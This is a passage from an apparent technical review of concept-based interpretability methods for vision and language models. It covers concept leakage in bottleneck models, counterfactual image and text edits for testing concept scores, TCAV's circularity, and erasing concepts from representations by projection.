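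This repair is less secure than the algebra might suggest. The encoder is trained to predict the similarity between each phrase and the photograph, and these similarities are linear in the vision–language model's representation of the photograph. Given enough varied phrases, an encoder that learned them perfectly would preserve that representation, and a linear label predictor could again predict the class from it. With random words, the non-linear model still classified roughly 60% of photographs correctly, compared with 1% by chance. Tapli and colleagues recommend further checks for leakage in their own models.

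They also propose a test that needs no training. For each photograph, it converts the 100 highest concept scores to probabilities and computes their entropy. The entropy is at most 4.61 and is lower when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law concepts. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts, so the vision–language model responded only slightly more selectively to attributes such as "black wings" than to legal terms.

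Another safeguard is to limit how many concepts each prediction uses. *VLG-CBM* proposes reporting the average number of concepts a model uses per class, so that models can be compared at the same small number. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branch point its own short list of concepts. They report that this matches the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck and reduces the benefit of random concepts. Neither method tests what a concept score responds to, though, and a single "loud, rasping voice" score could still identify a species.

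A comparable baseline for human-labeled data would be to assign each CUB species 112 random attributes and train the usual bottleneck on them. If this model recognised species as well as the one trained on real attributes, species accuracy would not be evidence that the real attributes matter. Like the control tasks for probes, this baseline needs no new photographs.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not every leak is a defect, because concept lists are rarely complete. A model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles from its concepts, however well it detects those concepts. The list is incomplete if I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the image contains information about the class that the concepts do not. A model without leakage cannot use that information.

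To show the effect, he trained bottlenecks on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which gives the label predictor 500 additional unnamed numbers from the image, did so 73.3% of the time. The two had almost the same concept AUROC, 0.939 and 0.937. The hybrid, which started 26 points ahead, also had the higher average accuracy in a test that gave the models more and more of the true concept values.

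Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation divides into a part C̄_i that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder R_i, and two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the remainders together supply what the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), so the correctable part carries the class information that belongs to the concept. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

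His training method adds a loss for class errors that remain after setting every concept to its true value. A hybrid model trained with this loss shared, on average, 4.3 of its five highest-weighted concepts for a species with the non-leaky model. A hybrid trained without it shared only 2.0, while two non-leaky models with different random seeds shared 4.5.

The argument about incomplete lists is convincing, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it, but they reply that researchers must still find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. A hybrid at least makes this easy, because it keeps the additional information in separate numbers that don't have concept names such as "curved beak".

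The definition of benign leakage doesn't cover class proxies. Localisation limits how much class information the correctable part carries, but it doesn't restrict which part of the image that information comes from. With class-level labels, a perfect species lookup and a perfect beak detector would produce identical values for "curved beak", so the condition holds for both or for neither. The experiments on CUB have the same problem, because supplying "correct" values there means supplying the attribute list of the true species, which reveals much of the answer.

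*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that corrections can also do harm when leakage meets both conditions, at least approximately. A simple case, not taken from the proof, shows how. Suppose only one of two species has a curved beak, and a hidden number is 1 whenever the beak score points to the wrong species. The label predictor reverses its answer whenever the hidden number is 1, so it is always right. If a person corrects a wrong beak score, the hidden number stays at 1, so the predictor still reverses its answer and gets the species wrong.

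On CUB, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models with 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average class loss was at some point worse than with no corrections. A further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average worst harm by 92.6%. Class accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, but the average squared error of the concept scores was slightly higher with both added losses (0.146) than with neither (0.141).

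### What repairs cost

Other repairs try to reduce the class information in the scores. The table gives their effects on CUB, from Saralajew and colleagues for patches and instance-level labels, Almudévar and colleagues for the penalty on information beyond the concept, and Galliamov and colleagues for the rest:

| Change to the model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent instead of joint training | 70.8% to 63.9% | 95.6%, unchanged |
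| 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image | 72.1% to 42.8% | 95.8% to 90.4% |
| Penalty on information beyond the concept | 77.6% to 73.5% | 96.3% to 95.8% |
| Penalty on information about the image | 70.8% to 72.7% | 95.6% to 96.1% |
| Instance-level instead of class-level labels | 72.6% to 58.2% | 94.8% to 80.2%, on different labels |

Independent training lowers species accuracy by seven points compared with joint training but leaves concept accuracy unchanged, so concept accuracy does not show that a jointly trained model uses information beyond its concepts. In the patch model, by contrast, joint training lowered concept accuracy by 20 points. A likely reason is that features of the whole image can encode both the concept and the species, but those of a small patch cannot.

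Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Ĉ_i; X | C_i), the information that a concept's score carries about the image once the concept's true label is known. On MPI3D, the strictest version removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy on shapes fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, about what can be achieved from the concepts alone. They argue that such a drop is not a flaw, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts.

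The same penalty can favor class proxies on CUB, where concept accuracies around 96% suggest that the labels were class-level. If every crow has the label "curved beak: absent", the penalty is lowest when every crow gets the same score, whether or not its beak is visible. A species lookup already gives every crow the same score, so the penalty leaves it unchanged, while a real beak detector is penalized because its score varies with the view.

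Galliamov and colleagues penalise all information that the concept scores carry about the image, while rewarding information about the class. On CUB, this raised species accuracy in all seven kinds of bottleneck they tested. Results on the animal dataset AwA2 were mixed. With one version of the penalty, the accuracy of an independently trained bottleneck with rounded scores fell from 83.6% to 82.3%. The gains on CUB are not what one would expect if the penalty removed class cues. A score that encoded only the species would do well under this objective, so models trained with it need the localisation and occlusion tests as much as an ordinary CBM does.

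Instance-level labels address the cause of the problem, because a model can no longer get every concept right by recognizing the species and looking up its concepts. They moved body concepts away from the head in the patch model, but they also lowered the joint CBM's species accuracy by 14 points and widened the CEM's bypass gap from 7.2 to 15.3 points. When noisy labels make the concept scores less useful, a model that can bypass them benefits more from doing so. Better annotation would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but removing the CEM's bypass requires a label predictor that receives only the scores.

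## Change the evidence and keep the class

No real blue jay has a yellow crown, so real photographs can't show whether a "yellow crown" score would respond to one on that bird. A researcher can test this by repainting the crown in a photograph, leaving the rest of the bird unchanged, and comparing the score before and after. Such counterfactual pairs supply the exceptions that class-level labels lack, and the method works for any score from a probe, a dictionary feature or a bottleneck.

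### Make the pairs and measure the change

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a concept, some classes that usually have it and some that usually lack it.
2. Edit inputs to add the concept, remove it, or replace it with an alternative, such as a black bill with a yellow one.
3. Have people check the edits. The concept must have changed, the other concepts must not have, and the class should still be recognisable.
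4. Compute the signed change, which is s(x′) − s(x) if the edit adds the concept and s(x) − s(x′) if it removes it. A positive value always means that the score moved in the right direction.
5. Use the same tool to make an unrelated edit x″ to the same input, such as recolouring the legs. Compute its change with the same sign and subtract it.

For an added concept, the last two steps give

(s(x′) − s(x)) − (s(x″) − s(x)) = s(x′) − s(x″).

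The original image cancels out, which leaves a comparison between two edited images. Any effect of editing itself on the score therefore cancels too.

The next table imagines three scores that all carry the name "yellow crown". Each counts as "present" above 0.5.

| Edit or measurement | Detector | Class proxy | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay, crown painted yellow | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.1 |
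| Yellow warbler, crown painted blue | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.1 |
| Blue jay, legs painted red | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.1 |
| Average signed change for the crown edits | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct after adding yellow | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct after removing yellow | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The signed change identifies the detector but can't distinguish between the other two scores, which differ only on the yellow warbler. The constant score would get a perfect result on a test that only removes concepts. As with masking, accuracy can hide a response. A score that moved from 0.1 to 0.4 would still count as wrong, but it would not be a pure class proxy.

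### Erased digits and inseparable shapes

Heidemann and colleagues, who found that bill concepts were still predicted after the bill was erased, use such edits to measure what they call concept removal accuracy. They take the images where the model correctly detects a concept and calculate the share for which the prediction changes to "absent" once the concept is removed. A model that switched to "absent" after any edit would score perfectly, so unrelated edits need to be tested too.

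Results from edited images can contradict results from unedited ones. In one set of traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 often appear together, with a correlation of 0.64. On unedited test images, the model was about equally accurate on "1" whether or not the two labels agreed, but less accurate on "2" when they disagreed, which suggests that it had learned the 1 and had trouble with the 2. But erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. The predictions also varied widely between training runs, and in some runs neither digit seemed to matter. This is a single example, but it shows how a third, unlabeled cue can make a comparison based on two labels misleading.

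Generated images allow the same test on a large scale. Heidemann and colleagues ran their experiment with the torus and the icosphere for all 15 pairs of six shapes. Each scene had two to four solids, and in the test scenes all shapes varied independently. Five of the pairs:

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
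| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% | 144.9% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% | 144.5% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% |

The 43.1% accuracy for the icosphere is worse than a coin toss. A short calculation, not in the paper, explains why. Suppose the network gives the same answer for both shapes. It can get both right only if the test scene contains both or neither. If scenes have two, three or four different shapes equally often, 44.4% of scenes contain both or neither. In all other scenes, exactly one of the two answers is right, whatever the network predicts. The two accuracies should therefore add up to 144.4%.

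For all 15 pairs, the sum lies between 142.6% and 146.2%, so the network seems to have learned one score per pair and used it for both shapes. For the torus and the icosphere, that score is a torus detector. For the sphere and the icosphere, the network gets 72% on each, as it would if it responded to either shape.

An ordinary test set would not reveal any of this, because it shares the training set's correlations. Heidemann and colleagues showed this with a milder correlation of 0.89 and half the training data. Standard test accuracy looked fine for both the torus and the icosphere, but concept removal accuracy and accuracy on scenes with only one of the two shapes were visibly lower for the icosphere.

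Giving more weight to scenes with only one of the two correlated shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. At a correlation of 1, there are no such scenes to weight. Heidemann and colleagues also trained a separate network for each shape. This reduced the loss of accuracy on other shapes but didn't restore it on the correlated ones. When the cube always appeared with the torus, a shared network's accuracy on the cylinder, which was not part of the correlation, fell to 77.2%. Training a separate network for the cylinder raised its accuracy by 21 points.

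### Birds with one attribute changed

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to photorealistic images of birds. It contains 38,400 generated images of CUB species, each showing a bird with one attribute that its species doesn't have.

The image generator they used, FLUX.1-dev, has difficulty with such birds too. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Like other diffusion models, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images in parallel from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they average the two noise predictions wherever these are similar, averaging less and less as the images take shape. This steers the first image towards a yellow crown, and they discard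 the second.

Bader and colleagues started with the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 of the generator's trial images, and with 45 attributes that a vision–language model identified in at least 90% of CUB photographs. They generated 500 images for each of the 1,485 combinations of a species and an attribute, and had the vision–language model name the attribute in each image. They kept the 50 correct images with the highest confidence and dropped combinations with fewer than 50 correct images, which left 831 combinations. Volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that the volunteers confirmed less than 90% of the time. They also removed combinations where the attribute was unreliable, the rest of the bird had changed too much, or the species already had the attribute. The final set has 768 combinations, with 50 images each.

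They tested whether several bottleneck models detect the new attribute in each image and whether the models detect that the old one is gone. The last column adds the first two and subtracts 100.

| Model and labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | All concepts, real CUB photographs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% | −7.6 |
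| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% | −11.7 |
| One network per concept, class-level | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% | +0.4 |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% | +32.9 |
| Independent CBM, instance-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% | +6.4 |
| Joint CBM, instance-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% | −5.8 |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% | +90.8 |

Bader and colleagues report that every model detects the new attribute less often than chance, which they put at 50%. That figure assumes a model guesses "present" half the time, but these models learned from labels that are mostly "absent". The networks trained on one concept each almost never predict "present", so their 79.4% accuracy on real photographs suggests that about four-fifths of the labels there are "absent". A model that ignored the image and answered "present" a fifth of the time would detect 20% of new attributes and reject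 80% of old ones. Bader and colleagues recognise this bias and note that high rejection of the old attribute often goes with low detection of the new one.

The combined figure removes most of the problem. A model that answers "present" with probability p whatever the image detects p of the new attributes and rejects 1 − p of the old ones, so it scores 0 whatever the value of p. A perfect detector scores +100. A model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes scores −100, because it misses the yellow crown and reports the blue one. The combined figure also changes one comparison, since instance-level labels made both CBMs worse at detecting the new attribute but slightly raised their combined scores.

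Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the class. Their opening example supports this: a CBM shown a blue jay with a yellow crown predicted exactly the concept list of an ordinary blue jay. On average, the models fail to detect the new attributes, but the averages don't fit a pure species lookup. The joint CBM's combined figure of −12 is much closer to the figure for ignoring the edit at random than to −100. Perhaps the edits had some effect on its scores, or perhaps it misclassified many edited birds as other species and predicted those species' concept lists. Recording which species each model predicts for the edited images would help decide between these explanations.

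The CEM did best by a wide margin. This is surprising because CEMs' scores barely fell when Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the bird. But this CEM got only 81.3% of concepts right on real photographs, hardly more than it would have by always answering "absent", so its lead may not carry over to a CEM with the usual accuracy of about 96%.

Bader and colleagues also tested vision–language models. Chance is defined differently for these models because they pick one answer from all the options for a question, such as every crown colour plus "none". With about ten options on average, a model that guesses at random finds the new attribute 9.3% of the time and avoids the old one 90.7% of the time.

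| Model | New attribute chosen | Old attribute avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2% | 73.1% |
| SigLIP 400m | 45.7% | 81.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| People | 92.4% | 97.3% |

EVA-CLIP's 46.8% is five times the chance level, even though it is close to the CEM's 45.7%. EVA-CLIP also chose the old attribute 22.4% of the time, more than twice the chance level. So its answers depend on both the visible crown and the kind of bird, but more on the crown.

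### Dictionary features before and after an edit

SUB has no "before" picture of the same bird, so it can be used to measure whether an answer is right but not how much a score changed. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two sets of before-and-after pairs. For synCUB, they gave an image editor a CUB photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and told it to change only that attribute. For synCOCO, they had the editor remove every object of one kind, such as umbrellas, from photographs of everyday scenes. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 scene pairs.

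The test of a sparse autoencoder has two stages. The first, matching, finds the features that best fit each concept's labels on the original photographs. One feature is often not enough. For example, "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies of a certain kind. The procedure therefore picks the feature that fits the labels best, sets aside the labeled images on which it is active, and repeats this on the rest until it has three features or the fit no longer improves. The concept counts as detected if any of the chosen features is active.

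Matching can't tell a concept from a class that goes with it. A feature for cardinals fits the label "red crown" fairly well. So the second stage applies the matched features to the edited pairs. Each bird edit adds one attribute and removes another. Let Δ_add be the average change in detection of the added attribute, and Δ_rem the same for the removed one. The perturbation score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

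Suppose the features for "spotted breast" switch on in 40% of the pairs that add spots and off in 5%, while the features for "solid breast" switch off in 30% and on in 5%. Then Δ_add is 0.35, Δ_rem is −0.25 and the score is 0.60, out of a possible 2. If traces left by the editor switched on both sets of features equally often, the effect would cancel when Δ_rem is subtracted from Δ_add. The scene pairs only remove objects, so such effects don't cancel, and a feature that switched off in every edited image would get a good score.

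As a sanity check, Klotz and colleagues ran both stages on an untrained sparse autoencoder and on random activations. The perturbation score dropped to nearly zero on both, and the matching score also fell clearly. Three measures from earlier work did worse: one barely distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders, another distinguished them on only one of the two datasets, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder. The perturbation score is therefore safer than the automatic-label scores that were similar for trained and randomised language models. But features that follow only the species would also score zero, so a score near zero can't distinguish them from the features of an untrained autoencoder.

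Klotz and colleagues then varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 features, using four kinds of sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations. Larger dictionaries have more features that could match a label by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. On birds, the matching score of the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active per image, still rose up to 2,048 features, but its perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, the matching score rose with dictionary size for all four kinds, but the perturbation score eventually declined for three of them.

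A likely reason, though they didn't test it, is that a large dictionary can include features that each respond to a single species. Three such features can fit the label "red crown" well and still not respond when a blue jay is given a red crown. Similarly, the four images that most activate a feature matched to "sports ball" suggest that it responds to tennis rather than to sports balls in general, since all four show tennis and one has no ball in it.

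The pattern has exceptions. For two of the four kinds of autoencoder on birds, matching and perturbation scores rose and fell together. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the decline was smaller, and one kind of autoencoder did best on the bird edits with its largest dictionaries. CUB is a small dataset, and Klotz and colleagues saw signs of overfitting there. Their advice to prefer moderate dictionary sizes may therefore not apply to language-model dictionaries trained on far more data.

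They also measured how often an edit switched the detection of attributes it should have left alone. This happened in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low and conclude that it can't explain the high perturbation scores. The switches go in both directions, so they partly cancel in a signed average, which supports that conclusion. But a one-in-five chance of a wrong switch is high for a single feature on a single image, so one edited pair is weak evidence.

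### Rewritten reviews and generated records

Text is easier to edit than photographs, because a writer can change what a review says about the food without leaving visible traces. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit had a goal, such as making the food sound bad or removing any mention of it, and workers were told to keep everything else the same. The resulting 15,089 texts cover four aspects of a meal: food, service, ambiance and noise. Five other workers labeled every aspect of every text and gave the text one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

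The class here is the star rating, and an edit can't hold it fixed, because better food makes for a better review. A "good food" score that merely followed the overall rating would therefore rise when the food improved, and would pass a test with food edits alone. Edits to the other aspects expose it. The table gives the average change when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in the workers' ratings and then in the predictions of a BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the stars:

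| Aspect changed | Workers' rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

If the "good food" score is proportional to the workers' rating, a service edit will move it about half as far as a food edit (0.98 against 1.84). A real food detector should respond only to the food edit. BERT's predictions follow the workers' ratings well for food and noise edits, but change around 40% more than the ratings do for service and ambiance edits.

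Abraham and colleagues used the pairs mainly to test how well explanation methods, including TCAV, predict the change in a model's output after a given edit. The best method overall was a simple baseline that found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and took the difference in the model's output. Most of the more elaborate methods could not beat it, which is a reason to be wary of inferring a concept's effect from its direction.

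In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the restaurant had been different. In their three datasets, a fully specified process generates the text instead of a human writer. A causal graph sets the values of at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text of about 300 words from those values, a template and the details of an invented author. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same template, author and random values. The datasets cover interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements.

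The choice of counterfactual affects which methods look good. Having a language model rewrite the text predicts a concept's effect better than matching with similar texts on CEBaB, but worse on the new datasets, where the average error was 0.55 for rewriting and 0.34 for the best form of matching. Toker and colleagues suspect that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate the way people edit.

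These pairs are less suited to testing what a score detects, because changing one concept can change others. In the personal statements, gender affects education and work experience, so switching the applicant's gender may change both. A "gender" score that actually tracked work experience could then change too and pass the test. The symptom posts suit the test better. Their class is the disease, which causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease. Other symptoms that depend on the changed one may still change, so the researcher should include only pairs in which they don't.

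### Traces, side effects and unfamiliar images

Editing software can leave subtle marks across a whole image, and a score may change because of these marks rather than the concept. One control is to run the editor with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images and measured how far a vision–language model's answer probabilities shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one answer format, the empty edit shifted them by 0.035, and removing an object shifted them by a further 0.061. When the model reasoned step by step, the shifts were 0.079 and a further 0.060.

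The study concludes that editing traces alone don't explain the effect of removing objects, and its results support this. But without a correction for those traces, the measured effect would be far too large. In the step-by-step format, the empty edit accounts for more than half of the total shift, though some of that may be ordinary variation in the model's reasoning. An unrelated edit of similar size is a stricter control than an empty one because the editor has to repaint something.

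Side effects are more dangerous than traces because they can make a class proxy look like a detector. An editor learns from photographs in which concepts occur together. When it adds webbed feet to a bird, it may also add water behind the bird, and a "webbed feet" score that responds to water will pass the test. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that editing by text prompt often changes unrelated attributes or much of the background, and that the result depends heavily on the wording. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), stronger guidance toward the desired change made edits more effective but preserved less of the original image. That study also checks whether an edit can be undone, which is useful here because if painting the crown yellow and then blue again doesn't restore the original score, something else has changed.

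Several checks can catch an edit's side effects. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This would catch the added water, but not a change to the bill's shape when only its colour should differ. To catch the shape change, someone has to label the neighbouring concepts in both images.

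A classifier used to check edits can also miss faulty ones. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag doubtful bird pairs and reviewed only those by hand. When they later judged a mixed sample without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged ones. About a tenth of all the unflagged bird pairs may therefore be faulty. Faulty edits usually make a good detector look worse, so they could partly explain a low score.

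A blue jay with a yellow crown is also unlike anything the model has seen. A score that misses the crown might be a real detector that fails on strange images, just as a probe can fail on held-out classes because the concept looks different there. People scored 94.0% on SUB, so the attributes are easy to see, and Bader and colleagues made the task easier still by keeping only the clearest tenth of the images. But neither fact shows how well the models handle generated images in general. The score fell from 96.9% on real photographs, with both present and absent concepts, to 34.3% on generated images, with present concepts only. The missing control is a set of generated birds with their usual attributes. If a model detects the blue crown of a generated blue jay but misses a yellow one, the style of the images does not explain the failure.

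Some edits produce less strange images than others. Erasing a bird's bill leaves a kind of bird that doesn't exist, but replacing a black bill with a yellow one leaves a complete bird. Removing an umbrella from a street scene leaves an ordinary street. The problem is harder for medical images. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns that changing the appearance of fluid around a lung is not the same as changing the patient's disease, and that the edited combination of findings may not occur in any patient. This limits what we can learn about patients from the image pairs, but the pairs can still show whether a "fluid" score responds to the look of fluid, provided the editor hasn't altered other findings too.

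Researchers can also avoid editing altogether. Skirzyński and colleagues draw each cartoon robot from a list of its parts, so a researcher can change one part and redraw everything else exactly, but this works only for models trained on such drawings. For real images, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs unedited pictures from two groups that differ in the chosen concept, using the pairing with the smallest total distance between the network's representations. The pairs contain only natural images, with no traces of editing, but the method assumes that images with nearby representations are alike in all other concepts. It also introduces a bias. If the network represents the concept strongly, the closest pairs will tend to be those in which the concept is least visible, so the measured effect will be too small.

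Matched pairs also can't supply a combination that never occurs, such as the blue jay with the yellow crown. They work best for concepts that vary within a class, such as plumage that differs between males and females. If a score changes both with edits and between natural pairs of this kind, the changes are probably not explained by traces the editor left or by the strangeness of the images. If it changes only with the edits, the first thing to examine is what else the editor changed.

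## Remove the concept from the model's representation

If a concept score rises when someone paints stripes on a horse in a photograph, the score responds to stripes, but the network may not use it to reach its answer. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations instead of the photograph, either by moving them along the concept's direction or by removing that direction. If the direction also encodes the class, either edit can change the network's answer even when the network doesn't use the concept.

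### Why TCAV can give a circular answer

Kim and colleagues call the direction they fit to the concept photographs a concept activation vector, or CAV. Write v for the CAV and z_k(h) for the network's output for class k when the layer's activations are h. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S = ∇z_k(h) · v,

the rate at which the class output rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of class-k photographs with a positive S.

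In the last layer, the output is a weighted sum, z_k = a_k · h + b_k, so the gradient is a_k for every photograph. Suppose that the CAV points from the average activations of the random photographs, m_N, to those of the concept photographs, m_P. Then

S = a_k · (m_P − m_N) = (average z_k on concept photographs) − (average z_k on random photographs).

If the striped photographs are mostly zebras, S is positive for any network that recognises zebras, however it does so. S is also the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1.

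A small share of zebras among the striped photographs can make S positive. Suppose the zebra output averages 12 on zebras, 0 on random photographs and −2 on other striped things. If a share q of the striped photographs are zebras, S = 12q − 2(1 − q) = 14q − 2, which is positive when q exceeds 1/7. A network whose zebra output is slightly lower for other striped things than for random photographs can therefore get a perfect score for using stripes.

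In practice, the result holds only approximately, because the CAV comes from a linear classifier, often at an earlier layer, where the gradient differs between photographs. But a classifier that separates mostly zebras from random photographs does nearly the same task as the network's own zebra output, so the CAV will tend to point the same way as that output's gradient. This could explain why TCAV gave colour a perfect score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, although their network ignored colour.

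Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched how well each network classified photographs without captions. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish a picture from a caption. However, the photographs for the "image" concept were each class's own images, so the test provides no evidence that TCAV can distinguish a concept from a class.

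TCAV guards against meaningless directions by refitting the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. It keeps the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This filtered out a spurious result in which one layer of an image network seemed to recognise zebras by dots. But the circular case still passes, because the same zebras stay among the concept photographs in all 500 runs and the score is close to 1 every time. Weak effects can also pass. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.013, so an average of 0.54 is enough.

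*α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector and argues that scores can vary a lot because TCAV counts each photograph as either 0 or 1. Reducing this variation would not help in the circular case, where the score is already stable but wrong.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested the problem on a skin-cancer classifier. They trained it on images without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then inserted the artefact into test images, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe's score for the artefact still rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high throughout.

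Their own method splits the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the class, and gives any shared part to the variable with the largest weight. It assigned the artefact less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers. Giving the shared part to one variable prevents false alarms, but it can hide real use of a concept. If a network recognises zebras by their stripes, "zebra" will probably have the larger weight in its last layer and be assigned the variance that it shares with stripes.

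Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following up with targeted tests. In a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, their method attributed the output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than the decomposition because it doesn't depend on a rule for dividing shared variance.

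### What a projection removes

The simplest way to erase a direction w is to subtract each activation vector's component along it:

h′ = h − w (w · h) / ‖w‖².

Afterwards, w · h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe that supplied w gives the same output for every input. If the network then gets worse at its task, this suggests that it was using the concept but does not prove it.

In a toy example, a layer has only two numbers, the first for stripes and the second for the class. The probe's training photographs show only striped zebras, at (3, 4), and plain horses, at (−3, −4). The probe direction w = (0.6, 0.8) points from the horses to the zebras. It separates these striped and plain animals perfectly but gives more weight to the class than to the stripes.

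Now take two networks that share this layer. One reads only the class number and the other reads only the stripe number, and each answers "zebra" when its number is positive. The table shows what happens to the numbers they read when a researcher erases w:

| Animal | Activations before | Activations after | Class reader | Stripe reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra with stripes | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 4 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
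| Horse without stripes | (−3, −4) | (0, 0) | −4 to 0 | −3 to 0 |
| Zebra without stripes | (−3, 4) | (−3.84, 2.88) | 4 to 2.88 | −3 to −3.84 |
| Horse with stripes | (3, −4) | (3.84, −2.88) | −4 to −2.88 | 3 to 3.84 |

On ordinary zebras and horses, both networks drop from perfect accuracy to guessing, so we can't tell from the drop which of them used stripes. The erasure leaves the combination 0.8 × stripes − 0.6 × class, which is zero for ordinary animals but not for the exceptions. For the exceptions, both the stripes and the class are still readable after the supposed erasure of stripes. These animals also distinguish the two networks without any erasure, since the stripe reader classifies a striped horse as a zebra.

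### Amnesic probing and its random directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. One projection is usually not enough, because a new probe can find the property in another direction. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, erases its directions, trains another on what is left, and repeats this until a linear probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

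They added two controls. One erases the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct label for the erased property and retrains the part that predicts the word, to check whether that label makes up for the damage. Before erasure, BERT got about 94% of words right, with the words visible in its input:

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions erased | Words right, label given back |
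|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The last row supports the paper's main conclusion, that a probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use at that point. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information doesn't hurt the model's performance. The first row is much harder to interpret, because the erasure removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also ruins the model's performance.

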